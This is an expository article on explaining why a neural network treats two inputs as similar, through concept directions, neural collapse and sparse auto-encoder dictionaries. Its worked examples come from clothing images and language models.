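# Concept-based explanations of why a neural network treats two examples as similar

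## What it means for a network to treat two examples as similar

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. It computes in stages called layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list, and the last layer gives an output such as a class label. The list, or vector, of activations that a chosen layer produces for an input is the input's hidden representation at that layer. People who compare these vectors usually call them embeddings.

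A network treats two examples as similar when a function that compares the network's vectors for them returns a high number. Two inputs with the same class label in the data (a same-label pair) usually get a high number. Concept-based explanations try to account for this similarity in terms a person can follow, such as stripes, fur, negation, or a grassy background, and to show how much each one contributes.

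Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write a network as f = g ∘ h, where h takes an input x to its hidden representation h(x) and the prediction head g takes h(x) to the output. For text, the layers produce a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one). Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that a final step often averages or otherwise pools these vectors into one of fixed length, so that a sentence can be compared with a whole page.

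### Three similarity measures

Take two hidden representations a and b with d entries each. The usual measures are:

- the dot product, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d
- the cosine, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ = √(a·a) is the length of a
- the negative Euclidean distance, −‖a − b‖, which is 0 for identical vectors and falls as they move apart

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to see how the measures behave.

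| Pair | Dot product | Cosine | Negative Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 1) and (3, 1, 0) | 9 | 0.9 | −1.41 |
| (3, 0, 1) and (6, 2, 0) | 18 | 0.9 | −3.74 |
| (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) | 9 | 0.9 | −1.41 |

The second vector in the middle row is twice the one in the top row. This doubles the dot product, leaves the cosine unchanged because it ignores length, and makes the pair much less similar by the Euclidean measure. The measures disagree only because of length. Since ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b, all three rank pairs in the same order once every vector has length 1. Opitz and colleagues add that the dot product and the cosine correlate strongly in practice. Still, *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) points out that no single distance measure defines similarity in general, so an explanation of a score has to begin by stating which measure produced it.

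The top and bottom rows show a different problem, which is that every measure in the table gives the two pairs the same score even though they may be similar for different reasons. Suppose the first entry tracks stripes, the second a V-shaped neckline and the third a plain grey background. The top pair is then two boldly striped garments, and the bottom pair is two garments with little in common except the background. Someone who sees only the 0.9 cannot tell whether a pair shares stripes or a background.

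### Similar in what respect?

Philosophers studied this problem before embeddings existed. Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled". Similarity can't mean sharing at least one property, because any two things do, and it can't mean sharing every property, because no two things do. Counting shared properties doesn't work either. If any class of things counts as a property, then in a universe of n things every pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so all pairs are equally similar. With three things, for example, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three.

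The remaining option is to count only the important properties, but which properties are important depends on the person and the occasion. Goodman's example is luggage at an airport check-in. A spectator notices shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passenger cares about destination and owner, so they will disagree about which bags are most alike. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) give an everyday example in *Respects for Similarity*. A listener who is told that John is similar to Bill may have no idea what this means until the speaker adds that both are avid chess players.

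A trained network avoids part of this problem. Once someone has chosen a layer and a similarity measure, the network's weights determine which properties count and how heavily, and anyone who computes the score for a pair gets the same result. But the score comes with no readable description of those properties. Goodman also argued that specifying the respect in which two things are similar makes the similarity claim superfluous, because to call two shirts alike in being striped is only to call them both striped. This is a problem for a philosopher who wants to build on similarity, but it roughly describes the task of explaining a score, which is to replace the number with the properties that make it up.

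Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gave the replacement a formula. In his contrast model, A and B are the sets of features of two objects a and b, and

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

The function f measures how salient a set of features is. Shared features raise the similarity score and unshared features lower it, and the non-negative weights θ, α and β determine how much they count. Tversky's example uses block letters whose features are their straight strokes. If every stroke has salience 1 and every weight is 1, E and F score 3 − 1 = 2 because they share three strokes and differ in one. E and I share one stroke and differ in three, so they score 1 − 3 = −2.

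Tversky's model predicted human judgements of similarity reasonably well. In a study of vehicles, he weighted the features people listed by how often they mentioned them. Similarity ratings correlated at 0.84 with shared features alone, −0.64 with distinctive features alone, and 0.87 with the two together. But the weights changed with context, much as Goodman would have predicted. When participants were asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary.

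The standard measures are special cases or close variants of the contrast model. If each entry of a vector is 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the dot product counts shared features (θ = 1, α = β = 0). The negative squared Euclidean distance subtracts one for each distinctive feature (θ = 0, α = β = 1). The cosine divides the number of shared features by a term that depends on how many features each object has. The choice of measure therefore determines whether an explanation will mostly concern what two inputs share or how they differ.

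The three measures are also less flexible than human judgement. They are symmetric, whereas Tversky found that people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Medin and colleagues argued that people also decide which respects matter while comparing. A network that encodes each input separately cannot do this, because a shirt gets the same vector whichever garment it is later compared with. A person and a network can therefore disagree about a pair even when both have picked up the same properties.

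### Concepts, directions and coordinates

Tversky could get his features by asking people to list them. A hidden representation doesn't come with such a list, so researchers have to find the features in the vectors. In this field, these features are called concepts.

A concept is a property of inputs that a person can name or recognise from examples. Definitions vary, as Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*. Under the most common one, a concept is anything that natural language can describe, so "ear", "fluffy" and "fluffy ear" all qualify. Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function that maps each input to a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values between for degrees. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) starts from a relation between a set of examples and a symbol, such as red things and the word "red". *Interpreto*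 (2025), which describes a software library for explaining the transformer networks behind most language models, defines concepts more strictly, as interpretable features that the model uses. A definition without that last requirement seems safer here, because whether a network's similarity scores depend on a given property has to be tested.

A concept direction is a vector in the layer's space that represents one concept. Early methods tied a concept to a single neuron, which is one entry of an example's vector. Lee and colleagues call this overly simplistic because networks spread information across many neurons. The standard now is a direction with a weight for each neuron. If the stripe direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), five units of stripe add (3, 4, 0) to a garment's vector, so the stripe information is spread across the first two entries.

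The full set of directions v₁, …, v_k is the concept dictionary, and it describes a hidden representation as

h(x) = u₁(x) v₁ + u₂(x) v₂ + … + u_k(x) v_k + r(x).

The numbers u₁(x), …, u_k(x) are the concept coordinates of x, also called its code, and they give the strength of each direction in x's vector. The residual r(x) is the part of the vector that the dictionary does not capture. Sparse auto-encoders are a common way to learn both the directions and the coordinates. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as rebuilding each vector from a code with many more entries than the vector, only a few of which are non-zero.

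Writing a representation as a weighted sum is an assumption. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, use such sums with 1,500 concepts to explain similarity between photographs of clothes. They regard the sum as a first-order approximation and accept that it may miss more abstract or relational kinds of similarity.

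### Questions that are easy to confuse with this one

Most concept-based work tries to explain why a network gave an input its label. For example, Kůr and colleagues note that the presence of wheels may help explain why a classifier outputs "vehicle". Such an explanation covers a single input's whole path through the network to the prediction head, whereas a similarity score is computed from the hidden representations of two inputs. Opitz and colleagues stress that this score depends on how the two inputs interact, because their embeddings are multiplied together, and that methods built to explain classifications therefore cannot be applied unchanged.

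The answers can also differ. In the bottom row of the table above, the background entry supplies all 9 units of the dot product. If the prediction head used only the stripe entry, the background would explain why the two garments are close but would not affect either label.

Concept-based explanations of similarity concern two inputs inside one network. Researchers also study how closely two networks, or a network and a brain, resemble each other. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Researchers typically measure it by presenting the same stimuli to each system. One of its older names is "representational similarity", so it is easily confused with similarity between inputs. Agreement between systems does not explain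 why either one treats two inputs as similar. Two networks could give the same similarity score to every pair of garments, with both scores depending on the studio wall.

### Two striped garments

As an example, Roberts and colleagues compare a striped shirt and a striped blouse using DINOv3, a general-purpose image network not tuned for fashion. There are simpler ways to explain why the network treats the two as similar, but they have limits.

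One approach is to show neighbours. *NObSP* (2026), for example, shows each prediction with the training samples whose contribution vectors (lists of how much each part of the network adds to the output) are most similar to the input's. For the shirt, a viewer might see several more shirts. If all of them are striped, have collars and hang in front of the same wall, the viewer still has to guess which of these features matters.

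Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, found that people can guess wrongly why a network treats two images as similar. They studied a bird classifier that explains its labels by showing similar patches from training images. One patch came from a spotted catbird, and a viewer would probably assume that it matched because of its green colour. When the researchers altered one visual property at a time and recomputed the similarity score, they found that colour hue was unimportant and that the match depended on texture, contrast and shape.

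A heatmap instead marks the regions of an image that contribute to the score, and some versions add an attribute label such as "striped". Roberts and colleagues grant that a labeled heatmap may capture the main reason the shirt and blouse match, provided somebody defined the attribute beforehand, but it cannot cover the other reasons.

Their own answer is a ranked list of concepts with an importance for each. Stripes rank first, and the rest of the top five are the neckline, shirt patterns, curves, and a concept that seems to stand for the contrast between a garment and its background. The background concept is the most useful to know about because a shop that recommends clothes probably wouldn't want it to count. A designer who sees it on the list can choose fine-tuning data to weaken it or remove its contribution from the score. The researchers also looked for other pairs that were alike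 for the same reasons as a given pair. In one example, matching on the cosine score alone returned plain shirts, while matching on the concept importances returned striped ones. They show only four pairs, which illustrate the method but don't measure how well it works.

### The steps of a concept-based explanation

Methods differ a good deal in the details, but most of them go through the same stages.

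1. **Choose a layer and a measure.** Both choices change the answer. Roberts and colleagues take the last layer before the output and report results for the cosine and the negative Euclidean distance.
2. **Obtain concept coordinates for both inputs.** The directions can come from an auto-encoder that works without labels, or from examples that people have marked as showing a concept.
3. **Divide the score.** One way is concept deletion: subtract a concept's contribution from a hidden representation and see how far the score drops. In the top row of the table, deleting stripes from either garment takes the dot product from 9 to 0.
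4. **Name the concepts.** An auto-encoder returns numbered directions, and the word "stripes" comes from a person who has looked at the image patches that activate a direction most. For text, *ConSim* (2025) lists the five words that most activate a concept, or has a language model propose labels, and it calls the question of how best to represent a concept open.
5. **Test the result.** Faithfulness tests check whether the explanation reflects what the network computes, and studies with people check whether they read it correctly. Accurate reconstruction of the vectors is not enough, because, as *Binary Sparse Codes* warns, a code can rebuild an input precisely and still fail to place similar inputs near each other.

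## How shared labels shape the hidden representation

The choice of layer matters most for pairs of examples with the same label. Near a classifier's output, their hidden representations can become so alike that they provide almost no basis for an explanation except the label. How alike they become depends on the network, the labels and the layer.

### Why same-label inputs draw together

The prediction head of a classifier is usually linear. It has a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each of the C classes, and it gives an input with hidden representation h the label with the highest score w_c·h + b_c. Training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which falls as the correct label's score rises above the others. For every image of a shirt, training moves h towards the shirt weight vector and away from the rest, so the representations of all the shirts move the same way. They keep moving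 after the network labels every training image correctly, because the cross-entropy is still above zero.

Differences within a class mostly don't affect the loss. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) shows this by splitting the loss for fine labels, such as dog and cat breeds, into the loss for the coarse labels, dog and cat, and a part that measures confusion between breeds of the same species. A network trained on coarse labels minimizes only the first part, so telling a beagle from a poodle doesn't lower its loss unless it also helps tell dogs from cats.

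But keeping beagles and poodles apart doesn't hurt classification either, because a change in h at right angles to every w_c doesn't change any of the scores. Breed differences can therefore remain in those directions unless something else removes them, most likely the penalty on large weights that most training includes.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured where this process ends. They trained 480 image classifiers, covering three architectures and seven datasets, well past the point of zero training error. The vectors in the last layer before the head settled into a simple pattern, which they called neural collapse. Write μ_c for the mean vector of class c and μ_G for the mean of all the vectors. The pattern has four parts:

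1. **Variation within classes vanishes.** Each vector approaches its class mean. The usual measure is NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C, where Σ_W is the covariance of vectors around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around μ_G, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. Roughly, it divides the spread within classes by the spread between them, and it falls towards zero.
2. **The class means spread out evenly.** The centred means μ_c − μ_G approach equal lengths and pairwise cosines of −1/(C − 1).
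3. **The head lines up with the means.** Each w_c ends up pointing along its centred class mean.
4. **The decision becomes a nearest-mean rule.** The head picks the class whose mean is closest to h.

The value −1/(C − 1) is the lowest cosine that all pairs can share. If C vectors of length 1 have a common pairwise cosine ρ, their sum has squared length C + C(C − 1)ρ. A squared length can't be negative, so ρ is at least −1/(C − 1). Centred means of equal length reach this limit because they sum to zero. The cosine is −0.5 with three classes and about −0.11 with ten.

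There are theoretical reasons to expect collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that collapse characterises the minimum of the cross-entropy when classes are equal in size, and *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theoretical case to two modern families of architecture. But *Neural Collapse by Design* also notes that standard training does not enforce collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of it in an image network and a text network, each tested on two datasets, over a standard number of training steps.

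Collapse also occurs mainly on training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the representations in a ResNet-18, a common image network, did not collapse on test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Labels will therefore often leave more to explain about a pair of new images than about a pair from the training set.

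### What collapse leaves to explain

If collapse is complete, every shirt has the same vector, so any two shirts have a cosine of 1, a Euclidean distance of 0, and the same concept coordinates in any dictionary. A dictionary might still break the shared vector into amounts of "collar" and "sleeve", but the breakdown would be the same for two striped shirts as for a striped shirt and a plain one. It would describe the label "shirt" rather than the pair, and averaging explanations over a same-label group would add nothing.

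Explanations of different-label pairs also become less informative because the centred class means are all equally far apart. The mean for tabby cats, for example, is no closer to the mean for tigers than to the mean for trucks. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) found that their networks learned to separate broad categories in early epochs and specific classes later, and that the final phase of training removed the relations between classes from the layer's features.

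In practice some variation within a class remains, and even a small amount can affect the explanation. Suppose striped shirts have the vector (10, 0.3) and plain shirts (10, −0.3), so that the first entry tracks the class and the second tracks stripes. The cosine is 1 for two striped shirts and 0.998 for a striped and a plain one. In the dot product between two striped shirts, the class contributes 100 and stripes contribute 0.09. If there are equally many striped and plain shirts, the class mean is (10, 0). After subtracting it, the cosine is still 1 for two striped shirts but −1 for a striped and a plain one. So "both are shirts" is a fair explanation of the raw score for two striped shirts, while "both are striped" explains why they are closer than a striped and a plain shirt.

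### Classes that survive a merged label

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu tested whether real networks keep this kind of remainder in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023). They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five without regard to meaning, so that airplanes shared one label with dogs, and cats shared another with ships. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its hidden representations collapsed into five clusters by the standard measures.

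The original classes were still separate within each cluster. The researchers compressed the vectors to two dimensions and used a clustering algorithm to split each merged class in two, without showing it the original labels. They then trained a new linear classifier on the same vectors, using the ten resulting groups as labels. With the groups matched to the true classes in the way that gave the highest accuracy, the classifier scored over 93% on the ten-class test set, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The structure was still there after 1,000 epochs.

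This doesn't show that every distinction survives, because the clustering algorithm was set to find two groups, and dogs and airplanes are very different classes. Yang and colleagues also trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar classes. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, as did crabs and lobsters, though buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed separate from the bicycles and motorcycles. Classes separated much more cleanly when they were grouped into superclasses at random. The effect also depended on the architecture, appearing in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG.

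Two theoretical results on whether a network separates groups that share a label make different assumptions about the data. Yang and colleagues proved that a small network keeps two clusters apart under one label when the clusters' centres are at right angles, meaning they have no feature in common. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) assumes instead that the subclasses of a class share a feature and that each also has one of its own. Because the shared feature appears in every example, neurons that detect it grow faster than neurons for the subclass features, by a factor of roughly the number of subclasses. At the end of training the network "almost cannot detect subclass features". Ordinary labels seem closer to this second case, since people usually give things the same label because they have something in common. For explaining why a network treats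 two shirts as similar, Yang and colleagues' result is therefore probably too optimistic about how well the network separates subclasses.

Newer evidence from biology is more encouraging. *BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) trained an image network to match 214 million pictures of organisms with text giving their place in the taxonomy. The labels don't include age or sex. Yet as the training data grew from 1 million images to the full set, the network got better both at recognising a species across life stages and at telling juveniles from adults. Differences within a species also came closer to being at right angles to differences between species. The paper proves that, once species are well separated, variation in these perpendicular directions doesn't interfere with the training objective, much as changes at right angles to a linear head's weights don't affect its output. Unlike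 an ordinary classifier, however, BioCLIP 2 started from a general-purpose network and continued to train on general images, which may have helped preserve such details.

### Finding the finer groups without labels

Yang and colleagues knew which classes they had merged. Someone who wants to explain an existing network usually doesn't know what subgroups to expect. Chang, Kwon and Choi (2023), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, look for them with what they call relaxed decision regions. The method works on networks whose neurons are either on (a positive activation) or off:

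1. Record which neurons are on and which are off for a target image.
2. Find the images with the most similar on-off patterns, counting the neurons that differ. The researchers suggest a group of 5 to 10, including the target.
3. Among the neurons that are in the same state for the whole group, pick the 9 to 15 whose states best distinguish it from the rest of the data.
4. Collect every image that matches the chosen neurons' states. These images form the region, and a person looks at them to see what they share.

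In image classifiers, the regions grouped images by subclass, shape, the presence of crowds, colour scheme and how far a flower had opened. To measure the grouping by subclass, the researchers used networks trained only to tell cats from dogs. They built a group around each of 50 random target images and computed its purity, the share of the group with the target's breed.

| Grouping method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
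|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed decision region | 0.351 | 0.408 | 0.346 |
| Nearest neighbours by on-off pattern | 0.303 | 0.328 | 0.329 |
| Nearest neighbours by cosine | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.283 |
| Nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.275 |

Purities of 0.35 to 0.41 are far above the 0.02 to 0.04 of a rival method whose regions were too broad to separate breeds, but most images in a typical group were still of the wrong breed. In the table, cosine neighbours shared a breed more often than Euclidean neighbours in all three networks, so the choice of similarity measure affects which structure a person will find. Chang and colleagues also observed that images with a small cosine distance tended to have similar on-off patterns. A region is evidence about what a network distinguishes, but it isn't a breakdown of a cosine score, because the method selects images by a different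 measure.

### How the layer changes the answer

The other way to find similarities beyond the shared label is to look at an earlier layer. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) measured collapse throughout three kinds of network on five image datasets. Variation within classes typically fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept growing to the end. A layer well before the last can therefore have already lost most of the differences within a class, so moving back one or two layers may not be enough.

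CIFAR-100 was an exception, where within-class variation did not fall significantly during training. This was probably not a fixed property of the dataset. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six hidden layers, the same shape as one that Parker and colleagues used, and NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100 and from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10. *Flat oceans* (2026) also found that the strength of the effect varied with the layer and the activation function, the non-linear step that each neuron applies. Anyone explaining a same-label pair should therefore measure NC1 at the chosen layer instead of assuming a value.

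Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found two further reasons for caution about the last hidden layer. For a typical class, 24% to 56% of its neurons were off for every image, and most of these were on for some other class. Directions learned from such a layer may well track labels more than properties shared across labels. The correlations between neurons within a class also became less consistent between random halves of its images. The remaining variation may therefore be an unreliable basis for concept directions, although the researchers tested only one simple type of network.

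Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, call two inputs internally similar if their activations at a layer are close, and externally similar if they have the same label. They want internal similarity to be a good guide to external similarity, since the network's internal structure would then match the world's. They checked this in LeNet, a small classic network that classifies handwritten digits, by plotting the activations of 4,096 test images in two dimensions. The images formed a separate cluster for each digit in the hidden linear layer, close to the output, but not in the first convolutional layer, close to the input.

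Hornischer and Leitgeb see the clusters as a sign that the later layer is working correctly, but they are also a sign that the label accounts for much of the similarity between examples. In the first layer, two images of a 7 may be close because of slant or stroke thickness, and an image of a 1 may be closer still. Chang and colleagues saw a similar shift in VGG19, where regions in lower layers captured spatial properties such as shape and those in higher layers were more specific to a class. Similarity in an early layer therefore leaves more to explain, but the explanation may have little to do with why the network gives two inputs the same label.

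The groups in a layer also don't have to match concepts that people would name. *In Search of Meaning* (Bíla and Farkaš, 2025) compares the two in a pilot study of a three-layer digit classifier. At each layer, Bíla and Farkaš trained one set of small classifiers to detect four visual concepts chosen by people, and another set to detect clusters that an algorithm had found in the same vectors. Both sets were more accurate in layers closer to the output, and the cluster detectors were more accurate than the concept detectors. Bíla and Farkaš point out that this difference comes partly from how clusters are defined, because a cluster consists of points that lie close together, while images that share a human concept can be scattered across the layer. A scattered concept can therefore be real but explain little about why two particular inputs are close.

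## Learning concept coordinates with auto-encoders

When concepts are not labelled, both the directions and the coordinates have to be learned from the hidden representations. The usual approach is to look for a set of directions that can be used to reconstruct each input's hidden vector from only a few coordinates.

### Factorising a layer

1. Run n inputs through the network and stack their hidden representations as the rows of a matrix A, with n rows and d columns. *CRAFT* (2022), a method for explaining image classifiers, uses random crops instead of whole images, so a concept can be a part of an object.
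2. Choose the number of concepts, k.
3. Find a matrix of codes U (n × k) and a matrix of directions V (d × k) that minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖², the sum of the squared errors over all entries.
4. Row i of U now holds the concept coordinates of input i, column j of V is concept direction j, and row i of A − UVᵀ is the residual.

Squared error alone doesn't determine the codes U and directions V, because for any invertible matrix M, the codes UM and directions V(M⁻¹)ᵀ give the same reconstruction. They can still explain a similarity score differently. For example, the vectors a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 3) have a dot product of 6. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each concept contributes 3. With the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), a has the coordinates 2.83 and 1.41, and b has 2.83 and −1.41, so the first concept contributes 8 and the second −2. Both pairs of directions reconstruct the vectors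 exactly, but with the first pair the inputs share two properties equally, while with the second they share one property and differ in another.

A constraint narrows the choice. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, treat several methods as the same problem under different constraints:

- **K-means:** each code has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, so an input has exactly one concept.
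- **Principal component analysis:** the directions have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other.
- **Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF):** neither U nor V has a negative entry.
- **Sparse auto-encoders:** a small network computes the codes, and only a few entries of each code are non-zero.

K-means is too coarse for most pairs because it only shows whether two inputs are in the same cluster. NMF is more useful because its concepts add together like parts of a whole. The second dictionary above is not a valid NMF dictionary because it has a negative entry. To encode a new image, CRAFT keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative u that minimises ½‖h(x) − uVᵀ‖².

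Because NMF uses no negative numbers, each concept's contribution to a dot product is zero or positive. An NMF explanation can therefore include reasons why two inputs are similar but not reasons why they aren't more similar. Plain NMF also requires non-negative activations, but many layers produce negative ones, so Fel and colleagues test two variants that work on any layer: Semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in the directions, and Convex-NMF, which builds the directions from data points.

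### Sparse auto-encoders

A sparse auto-encoder computes each code in one pass through a small network instead of searching for it. An encoder maps a hidden representation h to a code u = σ(Wh + b), and a decoder reconstructs the representation as ĥ = Vu + c. The offset c is the same for every input, so it doesn't belong to any concept, but it affects the dot product of two reconstructed vectors.

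The main variants differ in the function σ and in what they add to the squared error. The last column shows each rule's output for the encoder values (5, 2, 0.6, −3).

| Variant | Activation rule | Loss | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | replace negative values with 0 | ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ\|uᵢ\| | (5, 2, 0.6, 0) |
| TopK, with K = 2 | keep the K largest values, set the rest to 0 | ‖h − ĥ‖² | (5, 2, 0, 0) |
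| JumpReLU, with thresholds 1, 3, 0.5, 1 | keep a value only if it exceeds its concept's learned threshold | ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries) | (5, 0, 0.6, 0) |

The L1 penalty grows with every unit of activation, which makes the codes sparse but also makes the remaining entries too small. With one direction of length 1 and a true strength t, the code entry u that minimizes (t − u)² + λu is t − λ/2. If λ is 1, a stripe strength of 4 becomes 3.5 and a strength of 1 becomes 0.5. The product of the coordinates then falls from 16 to 12.25 (23%) for two strongly striped shirts and from 1 to 0.25 (75%) for two faintly striped ones. L1 codes therefore understate weak shared concepts by a larger proportion than strong ones.

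An auto-encoder can also make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions by the same factor, as *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) explains. To prevent this, training has to either fix the directions at length 1 or weight each entry's penalty by the length of its direction. Another common fault is dead concepts, which no input activates. About 20% of the concepts were dead in that paper's ordinary L1 auto-encoders with around 4,000 concepts.

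Fel and colleagues compared these methods on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, using 2,000 concepts and codes in which 90% of the entries were zero. R² is the percentage of the variation in the hidden representations that the dictionary reconstructs. Stability measures how closely the dictionaries from different training runs agree, and a score of 1 means their directions are identical.

| Method | R² | Stability |
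|---|---|---|
| L1 auto-encoder | 83.9 | 0.710 |
| TopK auto-encoder | 89.5 | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU auto-encoder | 89.9 | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.925 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5 | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal auto-encoder | 89.3 | 0.927 |

The two NMF variants leave a third or more of the variation in the residual, so a similarity explanation can't attribute it to any concept. Auto-encoders reconstruct much more of the variation, and they can handle millions of vectors because they train in small batches. Roberts and colleagues compared the three ordinary auto-encoders on collages of four small photographs. They swapped the concepts in which two collages differed and checked whether the similarity score matched the expected value. TopK came closest, and they used it for their dictionary of garments.

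### Retraining can change the concepts

The low stability of the TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say that two shirts are similar because of a particular concept. Fel and colleagues ran each method four times, changing only the random seed. They matched the directions of two dictionaries as closely as possible and averaged the cosines between matched directions. As a first approximation, they took an average near 0.5 to mean that half the concepts survive a rerun and half are new. The average alone can't establish this, because it would also be 0.54 if every direction turned by about 57 degrees.

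Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared individual concepts across auto-encoders and found that many were not shared. They trained nine auto-encoders, each with about 32,000 concepts, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They counted a concept as shared between two auto-encoders if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same concept in the other, with a cosine of at least 0.7. The cosines fell into a high group and a low group, and two auto-encoders shared 42% of their concepts. About 35% of the concepts in one auto-encoder appeared in none of the other eight. Two auto-encoders with 131,000 concepts each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

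Overlap rose with longer training and fell with more concepts or more active entries per code. L1 auto-encoders overlapped more than TopK ones, as they did in the DINOv2 results. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the layer's space but not a complete list of the features a network uses.

Fel and colleagues tried to fix the problem by keeping the directions close to the data. In an archetypal auto-encoder, every direction is a weighted average of real hidden representations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Averaging over the vectors from more than a million images would be too slow, so they first reduced the data to 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version in the table also lets each direction move a limited distance from its average. It rebuilt the vectors almost as well as TopK, and its stability was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK.

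This gain probably has little to do with the constraint. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that all the archetypal runs started from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training. They reran the public example, which uses DINOv2 and images of rabbits, and measured the distance between paired directions (1 minus the cosine, so lower is more stable). The distance was 0.433 for ordinary TopK with random starts, 0.243 for the archetypal version, and 0.068 for ordinary TopK started from the shared centres.

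They also trained archetypal auto-encoders from different random starts on a layer of Pythia 160M. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a direction to its nearest match in the other run was about 0.35, against 0.17 for ordinary TopK. The constraint had slowed convergence. They tested only one class of images and one language-model layer, and didn't search over settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere. It may also have other benefits, since on collages of known objects, the best single concept for each object in the relaxed archetypal version detected that object with 94% accuracy on average, against 81% for TopK. They didn't address this result.

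Brzozowski and Chung's remedy, aligned training, constrains the encoder so that each concept's encoder vector and decoder direction have a dot product of exactly 1. In their tests on two language models, this made dictionaries from different seeds more alike and almost eliminated dead concepts.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK auto-encoders on a layer of GPT-2, an older language model. Most concepts reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none, and the average chance of reappearing was about 75%. The stable concepts accounted for most of the reconstruction. Unstable concepts were active on fewer tokens (0.18%, against 0.44% for stable ones) and tended to track surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, against 11.3% for stable concepts.

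However, the unstable directions covered nearly the same region of the layer's space from run to run. The auto-encoders divided that region differently, much as the two dictionaries for (3, 1) and (1, 3) split the same total of 6 into contributions of 3 and 3 or 8 and −2. In a similarity explanation, the combined contribution of such a group of directions is probably more reliable than the contribution of any one of them.

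Identifying the stable concepts usually requires training several auto-encoders. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead predicts which concepts will recur from six statistics of a single training run. The prediction's AUROC, the chance of ranking a stable concept above an unstable one, was 0.869, compared with 0.610 when it used only how often a concept was active. The test used codes with 64 active entries. With 256, stability stayed near zero however long training continued.

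### How the settings affect a similarity explanation

If a dictionary is too small, its concepts overlap. Roberts and colleagues used only ten concepts for collages made from ten kinds of object. Removing the truck from one collage lowered its similarity to another that had a car but no truck. They attribute this to features the two vehicles share, such as wheels, windows and a chassis. With ten concepts, the dictionary had no separate direction for wheels.

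A large dictionary can separate such features but may also split one property across several concepts. The garment dictionary of 1,500 concepts has one for stripes and another for striped long-sleeved shirts. Two striped long-sleeved shirts may activate both, and then neither concept's contribution alone gives the full importance of stripes. Paulo and Belrose mention a related problem from earlier work, in which a concept for words beginning with L may not activate for "lion" because "lion" has its own concept. An explanation of why "lion" is similar to "lamp" could then leave out their shared first letter.

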